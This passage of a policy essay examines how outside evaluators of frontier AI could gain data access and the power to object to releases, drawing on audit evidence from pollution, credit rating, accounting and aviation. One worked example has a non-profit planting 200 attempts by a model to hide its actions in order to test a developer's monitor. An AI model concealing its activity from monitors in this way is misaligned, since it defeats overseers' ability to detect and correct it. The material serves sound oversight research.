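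One refusal shows how demanding the vetting can be. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how to run the process. The team applied through the Dutch regulator, and the Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its status, its independence from commercial interests, or its ability to keep the data secure, according to the regulator.

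A regulator that hands over private data about millions of people should check such things. But if experienced applicants fail most of the conditions, the regulator may not have made clear what evidence it wants, and each misunderstanding delays an application by nearly four months. Signs of this problem appeared before the portal opened. In *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò (2025) studied data access requests in 2024, when many countries held elections, and concluded that the requests were not handled as urgently as the risks required.

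Companies can also dispute what they have to supply. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data" and argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, ready-made datasets. A researcher who wanted to read individual moderation decisions might receive a table of monthly totals.

The clearest enforcement so far concerns a simpler part of Article 40, which lets qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, collect public platform data without a regulator vetting them first. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing such access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE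 de transparência* (2026) reported. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited about three years since the case began. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but even a very large fine does not give researchers the data they missed from a past election.

### Could the same right work for AI models?

The EU's Digital Services Act has begun to apply to one AI product. Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. Bruns (2026) calls the category odd in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, and explains that ChatGPT now includes search functions and the Act has no category for large AI services. The duties start four months after a company is notified, so OpenAI's should begin in December.

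Suppose a university team wants to know how ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide. Without an invitation, the team can pose as such users and record the answers, as long as OpenAI doesn't close the team's accounts. Under Article 40, it could also request data on how often real users raise the subject and how often ChatGPT directs them to help, which is much harder to get. The topic fits the law because systemic risks include serious harm to mental well-being. But OpenAI might argue that the law covers only conversations that involve a search. It could also have stronger privacy objections than a social network would, because people usually expect chatbot conversations, unlike posts, to stay private.

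Several features of Article 40 would work well in a law on frontier models. A public body would choose among applicants by published criteria, and a developer that thought a request was unsafe would have to propose an alternative. Researchers would have to disclose their funding and publish their results. These rules would address some of the faults in OpenAI's November agreements, which let the company decide who got access and whether to grant further requests.

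Other features of Article 40 suit platforms better than models. It covers data about services that tens of millions of people already use, so it does not cover an unreleased model or one used only internally. It also gives researchers data, whereas evaluators usually need to run experiments. Researchers might learn from records of ordinary use that nobody had yet obtained help with a biological weapon, but not whether a determined person could. An AI law would therefore need to grant the right to test specified versions of a model at one of the levels of access that Charnock and colleagues describe.

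Eighty working days is also too long for a test that has to finish before a release. A regulator could save time by vetting an organisation once every few years and ruling only on individual requests in between. This would suit a large university laboratory or a non-profit like METR, although METR's contracts with developers might raise questions about its independence from commercial interests. It would not help a freelance artist or journalist, who may not belong to a research organisation and mainly needs the developer not to close their account.

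## Should evaluators be able to object to a release, and with what effect?

Even if an evaluator has deep access to a model and is free to publish, the developer can still release the model the day after reading its warning. An objection power is meant to give that warning some effect. It could range from a right to disagree in public to a right to stop the release.

| Power | What follows an objection | Who decides about the release | Closest example |
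|---|---|---|---|
| Published dissent | Nothing has to happen | Developer | METR's and Apollo's right to publish conclusions |
| Reply with reasons | The developer must answer publicly | Developer | The response reports that Charnock and colleagues propose |
| Escalation to the board | Directors must consider the concern | Developer's board | Transluce's route to a board committee at OpenAI |
| Complaint with a deadline | The regulator must say what it will do | Regulator, if it has the power | British super-complaints |
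| Lawsuit | A court rules on whether someone broke the law | Court | US environmental citizen suits |
| Temporary halt | The release waits for a ruling | Regulator or court | Contested nuclear licences |
| Veto | The release cannot go ahead | Evaluator | None in frontier AI |

The right to publish a dissent is a disclosure entitlement, since nobody has to respond to the dissent, but it is the most that many evaluators have now. The order is only a rough guide to what works, because a three-year lawsuit may do less about a particular model than a complaint that a regulator must answer in two weeks.

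An objection also achieves little if the body that receives it has little power. If a law required the US government's testing centre to answer evaluators' objections but gave it no new powers, the centre could agree with every objection and the developer could still go ahead with the release.

### Escalation inside the company

Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements for embedded assessments: no formal procedure, escalation to a senior employee responsible for safety, escalation to the board or another oversight body, and escalation to government. None of these would let an evaluator halt or veto a release.

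METR's first pilot at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure, but when METR found a bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. Anthropic presumably wanted to fix this problem, though. A formal procedure matters more when the developer disagrees with the finding or when the remedy would delay an important launch.

The paper recommends making a named senior employee formally accountable for the developer's response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it declined any others. These steps would cost little and would expose poor reasons to public criticism. However, the senior employee may have an incentive to play down bad news, and the board may not be independent enough to overrule management. The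 paper also does not specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. If the assessment is not continuous, the evaluator may not learn that the developer ignored a warning until the next visit.

Charnock and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report on exceptional cases if the company's own procedures have failed. They acknowledge that this could discourage developers from taking part while assessments remain voluntary. A law requiring assessments would remove that problem, but it would also have to specify what the government must do with the report.

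### Complaints with a deadline

In Britain, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets some consumer groups make a "super-complaint" that a feature of a market, such as the way firms behave, is significantly harming consumers. Under the section *Super-complaints to OFT*, the competition regulator must publish a response within 90 days saying whether it will act. Several industry-specific regulators have a similar duty.

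Only groups that a minister has designated can make super-complaints. The UK government's *Super-complaints* guidance asks applicants to show that they are independent, to disclose their funding, and normally to have at least two years' experience of representing consumers. A group may not complain about a market in which its own commercial arm has an interest. It can lose its status for making frivolous complaints, but it doesn't have to make any complaints to keep it.

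In September 2025, the consumer group Which? complained to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that insurers were treating customers badly when they claimed on home and travel policies. The FCA replied 86 days later. It rejected the charge that it had intervened too little, according to Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown*. But in its *Response to Which?'s super-complaint* (2025), the FCA expanded a planned review of how insurers oversee outside claims handlers and added new work on sales practices. The response also lists two enforcement investigations, but these followed a review the FCA had published before the complaint, so not every action it lists resulted from the complaint.

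The procedure does not seem to have overwhelmed the FCA, which had received no super-complaints directly by March 2022 (FCA, 2022). The UK government has since extended the idea to online safety, which the communications regulator Ofcom oversees. By contrast, the European Commission does not have to act on an alert from its scientific panel on AI.

A 90-day deadline would be too slow for most disputes over a single release. It would suit a problem that several developers share, such as a weakness in how they all monitor their agents.

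### Paying somebody to object

A right to object is of little use to a group that can't afford to prepare a good case. In the United States, state commissions set the prices that many electricity companies charge and the profits they may earn. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates to argue for customers in these proceedings. The advocates receive everything the company files, can call their own witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. They have no vote, but the commission must base its decision on the evidence, so it cannot ignore theirs.

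*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a 2006 Illinois case in which Commonwealth Edison asked the state utility commission for an 11% return on its shareholders' investment. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and a consumer group's expert argued for a figure substantially lower than the company's. The commission then allowed 10.045%.

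The study covers all 1,349 major price reviews of American electricity companies from 1980 to 2007, in states with and without advocates. It controls for lasting differences between states and for companies' ability to choose when to ask for a price rise. Advocates lowered the allowed return by an average of 0.45 percentage points. That reduced an average company's annual operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%, and a household's annual bill by about $6. The estimated reduction in the allowed return was 0.83 points under a second method, designed to allow for the possibility that consumer-friendly states are more likely to create advocates.

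Advocates also seemed to shift costs from households to businesses, saving the average household another $42 a year. That estimate is less certain because it depends on only three states that created advocates in the relevant period.

The average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009, so the money at stake was large compared with the cost of objecting. The study shows that advocates influenced decisions, but not that they improved them. If a commission sets returns too low, companies may invest too little.

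Even so, this is encouraging evidence for giving evaluators a modest power to object. It suggests that an outsider with information, funding and a guaranteed hearing can change a regulator's decision without the power to bind the regulator. AI evaluators would have a harder task, because experts agree much more on how to measure a company's return than on how to measure a model's danger.

Companies were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a price review in a given year if their state had an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues think these companies may have controlled their costs better or put off asking for price rises. A frontier developer that disliked a release review could avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use, where an evaluator might have no right to object.

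### A hearing before the licence

In American nuclear licensing, outsiders can object before a reactor starts operating. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to grant a hearing to anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect. In 2025, the commission's rules usually required a group to show that one of its members had something at stake, often by living within about 50 miles of the reactor. The group also had to raise at least one issue more specific than the general danger of nuclear power, and support it with facts or expert opinion.

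In January 1984, a licensing panel refused to approve the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois. Local groups, including the Rockford League of Women Voters, had challenged the quality of the contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the panel approved the plant later that year after hearing about further inspections. By then, the company had had to give a much fuller account of whether its contractors had built the plant properly.

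The hearing had this effect because the company could not operate without a licence and had to prove that it deserved one. American frontier developers need no licence to release a model, so a hearing would have no government decision to influence unless Congress required one. The nuclear rules would also need adapting, because living within 50 miles of a reactor has no equivalent for a chatbot. A law could instead admit evaluators for their expertise, while still requiring a specific objection supported by evidence.

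### Suing when the regulator does nothing

Several American environmental laws let private groups sue polluters, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for public-interest groups. Under the Clean Water Act, a group must usually give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. Any civil penalty goes to the Treasury, though the court can make the polluter pay the group's legal costs.

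*Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) examines Justice Department data on environmental cases from 2001 to 2016. Only 18% of citizen suits targeted private parties, and most of the rest challenged government policies or decisions. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens filed 170 suits against private parties over those 16 years, or one for every 112 of the roughly 19,000 permitted facilities. State and federal officials took about 10,500 enforcement actions under the Act in the same period.

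The suits also clustered in states where environmental programmes were already strong, so they did little to compensate for weak enforcement elsewhere. *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) likewise found little evidence that citizen suits work as a backstop, and attributed this to limited resources and institutional barriers. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) found that the presence of organised groups influences Clean Water Act suits.

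Developers who fear a flood of lawsuits should find these numbers reassuring, but anyone who hopes lawsuits will make up for a passive regulator should expect less. *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that advocacy groups win about half the environmental cases they litigate, so most of the suits were probably not frivolous. The federal government wins about 70% of the cases it brings. Just as environmental suits cluster geographically, AI suits might cluster around the developers that publish most, because evaluators have evidence about those companies.

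In a current citizen suit over air pollution, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses the frontier developer xAI of running gas turbines for its data centres in Mississippi without the required permits. The Justice Department asked the court to let it end the case, arguing that the Constitution leaves enforcement decisions to the executive branch. The judge let the department join the case but not dismiss it unilaterally (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

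On 30 October 2026, the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act violate neither the president's constitutional powers nor the limits on delegating power to private parties. The judge did not decide whether xAI broke the law, and a higher court could disagree on the constitutional questions. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) noted while the government's motion was pending that no court had adopted the motion's central argument.

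If that argument prevailed, a president who favoured a developer could end cases that Congress had given evaluators the right to bring. That right would then no longer amount to formal standing.

### What American courts would allow

An evaluator that wants to sue in federal court also has to show that it has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule on American involvement in foreign projects that could harm endangered species. The Supreme Court found that their plans to return "some day" to see the animals were too vague to show such an injury. It also held that Congress could not give everyone a right to sue merely because the government was failing to follow the law. An evaluator that believes a model endangers the public at large would also struggle to show a concrete injury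 of its own.

An evaluator would have a better case if the developer had denied it information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters sought details of a lobbying group's donors and spending, which they believed election law required the group to disclose. The Court held that not receiving this information was a sufficient injury for standing, even though many other voters shared it. An evaluator with a statutory right to a developer's test records could therefore make a similar argument if it never received them.

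*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes that argument harder. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses seek damages over the inaccurate files. It also rejected most claims about flawed disclosures because the claimants had not shown that the flaws harmed them. An evaluator should therefore be ready to show what the missing records prevented it from doing. It can't rely on the cost of investigating the model, because the Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

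These limits apply to federal courts, not to federal agencies, and state courts follow their own standing rules. Illinois, for example, could try to let evaluators sue in state court to enforce its audit law.

A veto raises a different constitutional problem, because it would let a private body decide what a private company may do. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal companies and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Later decisions allow private bodies to assist an agency that keeps control. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, probably could not expel a firm before its government supervisor could review the decision. An evaluator's objection would be much safer legally if it went to a regulator with the final say.

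### One objection under three designs

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for frontier AI based on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of US release. They want seats reserved for public-interest organisations, and note that the proposal leaves open whether the body would have guaranteed access to models.

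Suppose a 30-day review of this kind is compulsory and a non-profit evaluator takes part. The developer claims its monitor catches at least 95% of the model's attempts to hide what it is doing. The non-profit plants 200 such attempts. The monitor catches 150 of them (75%), so the non-profit objects on day 18.

Under a **duty to reply**, the developer has a week to answer. On day 25, it replies that 40 of the 50 missed attempts used a tool that customers will not have. Without those 40, the monitor caught 150 of 160, or about 94%. The developer corrects its claim, promises to improve the monitor, and releases the model on day 30. The public now has a more accurate figure, and the developer has lost no time. But if customers later find a way to use the tool, the non-profit can do no more than point to its earlier warning.

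**A complaint to the regulator.** If the regulator had 90 days to respond, as in a British super-complaint, its answer could arrive on day 108, after the release. With a 10-day deadline, the regulator must rule by day 28. It repeats the disputed tests, finds that customers could connect the tool themselves, and allows the release on time if the developer blocks that connection. This result is better than the one under the duty to reply, but it requires a regulator with skilled staff, access to the model, and the power to impose conditions.

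Under a **temporary halt**, the objection blocks the release until the regulator rules, for up to 14 days beyond the planned date. If the regulator rules by day 28, the halt causes no delay. If it needs longer, the release could be delayed until day 44 at the latest. The risk of delay gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it also rewards an evaluator for waiting until day 29 to object. The law could set a cut-off at day 20, with an exception for evidence the evaluator could not have found sooner. It would also need to extend the cut-off if the developer provided access late.

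Suppose instead that the non-profit set up the monitor incorrectly, and the monitor really catches 98% of attempts. Under a duty to reply, the developer's staff spend some time explaining the mistake. A complaint also takes up the regulator's time. Under the temporary halt, the mistake could also delay the release by two weeks.

### Delay, mistakes and mandate

Whether the two-week delay is worthwhile depends on how often objections are right. If each day of delay costs $10 million, a 14-day halt costs $140 million. If a real flaw would cause $1 billion of harm that the halt would prevent, the halt's expected benefit exceeds its cost when the objection has more than a 14% chance of being correct. Nobody can estimate these amounts well for a frontier model, but the calculation shows why a halt makes more sense for severe dangers than for minor ones.

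The chance of a mistaken objection also rises as more groups gain the right to object. If five evaluators each had a 10% chance of mistakenly objecting to a given release, independently of the others, about 41% of releases would face at least one mistaken objection. If any objection automatically halted a release, halts could become routine even if every evaluator were fairly careful. Nguyen and colleagues describe frontier assessment as having no settled science, so a 10% error rate may be optimistic.

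Some objections would also be strategic. An evaluator might want publicity, or its funders might favour a rival developer or oppose frontier AI altogether. The British rules address some of this by requiring checks on a group's funding and allowing its status to be removed if it abuses the process. An AI law could also require a specific claim and supporting evidence, as in nuclear hearings, so that an evaluator could not object just because it thought the model should not exist.

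American law already provides for an automatic halt in federal contracting. When a losing bidder promptly challenges an award, work on the contract usually stops for up to 100 days while the Government Accountability Office reviews the case. The contracting agency can override the halt if the work is urgent. A similar override would be useful in AI if, for example, a delayed model contained an urgent security fix.

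Critics can fairly ask why an unelected evaluator should be able to delay a product that millions of people want. Consumer advocates have a better answer than AI evaluators do, because elected governors or attorneys general appoint most of them. In Britain, ministers designate super-complainants and Parliament can reject the designation. An AI law could use a similar procedure. The lack of a mandate is a very strong argument against giving evaluators a veto, but a weak one against letting them demand a decision from officials who have a mandate.

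The opposing risk is that developers will ignore findings that have no consequences. There is little direct evidence of this so far, partly because evaluators have mostly worked with companies that volunteered. Anthropic's quick repair shows that a willing company may not need to be compelled. But a developer that has announced a launch date and spent heavily on a model has much more reason to dispute a serious warning than to fix the problem.

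Approved evaluators should probably be able to demand a reasoned reply from the developer and a quick decision from the regulator, but only the regulator should be able to order a halt. Mistaken objections would then do fairly little harm, and public officials would still make the binding decisions. The consumer advocates' record suggests that a right to a reasoned decision can have a real effect. If the regulator missed its deadline, a court could step in, though in a federal court the evaluator would still have to prove that it had been injured itself. In the United States, Congress would first have to give a regulator the power to delay a release, because without that power even a successful objection would produce only advice.

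## When do third-party checkers in other fields fail, and what has helped?

Rights to see, publish and object help the public only if the evaluator is willing to use them against a developer. Frontier AI is too new to show how often evaluators would hold back, but other industries have relied on outside checkers for decades, and researchers have measured what happens when those checkers depend on the companies they check.

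### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. Existing safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its staff to have relevant qualifications, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed false reports.

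To test the reports, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% of readings were over it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

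Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
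- The colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up.

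Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and those plants cleaned up most. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

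The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, re-checks do less good if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

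Several conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in frontier AI. A second laboratory could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, and the regulator punished violations often enough for plant owners to care what auditors reported. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants. If a regulator oversaw only six AI developers and re-checked each one's yearly audit with a 20% probability, there would be a 26% chance that it re-checked none in a given year. It could re-check all six, but if a re-check disagreed with the audit, it would still need a way to tell which was right. That would be feasible for a narrow claim, such as how many planted attacks a monitor catches, but much harder for a judgement that a model's overall risk is low.

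### Who pays, and who comes back

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the audit team had audited the factory before. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations, so these differences amount to 0.6 and 0.3 fewer violations per audit.

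These effects are much smaller than Gujarat's, but the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues counted the violations auditors recorded and had no independent re-checks to show how many the auditors had missed. They also could not assign payers or auditors at random. They compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for the tendency of later audits to find fewer violations, which rules out many other explanations but not all.

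Some audits were weak for reasons unrelated to money. Teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more training courses found about one more violation, a larger difference than the one associated with who paid for the audit. All-male teams found the fewest violations, and mixed-gender teams found 7% more. An auditor who misses a problem may therefore lack skill or be looking in the same places as last time.

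Counts of recorded violations can also understate the pressure on auditors. Human Rights Watch reported that auditors had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. A brand that read only the audit report would miss these findings.

Rotating evaluators would be burdensome in frontier AI, as it would be for government examiners, because each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. If familiarity with a company reduced an evaluator's findings by only 4%, keeping an experienced evaluator might be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether the reduction would be that small.

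### Credit raters and competition

Ball's plan for private AI overseers relies on competition, as does Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to "who guards the guardians?" Credit rating agencies offer a test of this approach. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, usually for a fee from the borrower. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

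Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which the rating agency Fitch had grown at different rates. Where Fitch's market share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings. In one of the paper's calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with "investment grade" ratings. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. One possible reason is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces.

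Fitch did not enter industries at random, however. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it had simply grown where business was booming or defaults were hard to predict. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. A study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The evidence that competition damages ratings is therefore disputed, but none of these studies gives much reason to rely on competition alone to keep checkers honest.

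Studies also disagree about how ratings change when bond issuers pay for them. S&P charged investors until 1974, then began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P had been stricter, but after the switch its ratings rose to match Moody's, though only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in larger fees. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, viewed the change more favourably. He found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default than those paid by investors, so the higher ratings may sometimes have been more accurate.

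Charging someone else can also change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research finding that raters paid by investors may favour those investors' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Ownership may also bias ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated important companies more generously than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders had invested in them. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose donors fear the technology might overstate its risks.

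### Inspecting the auditors

American listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the auditors' work. This is a useful test of whether inspection helps when the client pays the auditor.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. After inspectors criticised a firm's audits of these controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% from a firm inspectors had criticised relatively little and 5.2% from one they had criticised heavily. Clients with serious errors in their accounts became more likely to receive adverse opinions, so the firms were not just issuing more of them indiscriminately.

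The board did not choose audits at random, and it could inspect every American firm with listed clients, so no American firms could serve as a comparison group. Some foreign governments, however, barred the board's inspectors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses and more doubts about clients' survival than those who were not. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2019), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once the inspection regime started, as they would if they trusted the news more. Together these studies are good evidence that inspection improves audits, though less direct than an experiment would be.

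Inspections work less well when auditors can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* examined accounting firms' checks on their own teams. Teams worked harder on the audits that were later inspected, then returned to their usual effort after a good rating. Gujarat's random, unannounced re-checks avoided this problem.

A faulty audit does not always mean the accounts are wrong. An audit industry analysis cited by NACD, an association of company directors, found that inspectors judged 31% of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major correction of a company's accounts. The industry benefits from this comparison, which also misses errors that nobody noticed. But inspectors mainly judge whether an auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. This kind of inspection would suit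 AI better than looking for one correct verdict, because an inspector can check whether an evaluator ran the tests it described even if experts disagree about what the results mean.

Oversight of the checkers can also weaken. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the share of deficient audits at the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year, while the earlier trend predicted 14% to 17%. The PCAOB's parent agency had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The post suggests that the board or its parent agency softened the findings, but says that this is speculation and that the firms may really have improved. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the board's deliberations secret.

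### Boeing's own representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and manages them. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Its new software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

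A House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the plane's certification describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

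A single case like this can show how delegation failed, but not how often it fails or whether the FAA's own engineers would have caught the problem. Manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades while flying became much safer. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions, so returning all the work to the agency might not have been enough.

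Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbidding managers to interfere with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. A checker on the company's payroll may need protection from ordinary personnel decisions as well as open threats. Outside evaluators have separate employers, which removes some of this pressure, but they may need the company's approval to do another evaluation.

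### The audits that platforms buy

The closest digital parallel is the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data and requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The platform chooses the auditor, which can't sell it related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to access relevant data and premises and to have its questions answered. If the verdict is not fully positive, the platform must respond in writing to any recommendations.

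Like frontier AI, this field has few clients and no settled standards. About two dozen services needed audits when the first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms did most of the work. Under the detailed rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor may reject them but has few accepted alternatives, so it can easily end up judging the platform by the platform's own benchmarks.

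The Act's rules on fees and related work are stricter than those in Illinois, but platforms still choose their auditors and can offer them repeat business, as companies could under Gujarat's old system. The Act also doesn't set up an equivalent of the American accounting board to re-check a sample of the audits. Large accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's auditors did, so the Gujarat result doesn't imply that 29% of the platforms' audit findings are false. But without re-checks, readers can't tell how accurate the published opinions are.

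### Charities and patient groups

A non-profit can depend on a company even if it doesn't sell audits. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy et al., 2017) examined 104 of the largest American patient groups. At least 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board. Only 12% had published a conflict-of-interest policy for the organisation as a whole. These figures show that the groups had ties to industry, but not that the ties changed what they did. A patient group may agree with a drug company because both sincerely want a medicine approved quickly.

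*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing whether money affects positions. It matches donations to non-profits from large companies' foundations with public comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a donation, the non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than at other times, and not because the two were using similar words to disagree. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

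Because the study compares the same company and non-profit over time, a general similarity in their views can't explain the results. The donations may have bought support, or the companies may have funded groups just when the two happened to agree. Bertrand and colleagues question how likely the second explanation is, because it requires such precise timing. Even if it is correct, officials who didn't know about the money would mistake a subsidised comment for independent support. In one case they describe, a dentists' association received $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation and went from calling soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay to calling the evidence unclear.

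This matters for tripartism because a group with a seat in regulation could lose its independence without signing a contract with the firm. Public funding is one alternative, and it can support effective opposition, as it did for the state-funded consumer advocates who won lower electricity prices. But those advocates depend on the state, which may be a problem for a group meant to watch the regulator.

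### Future jobs and access to information

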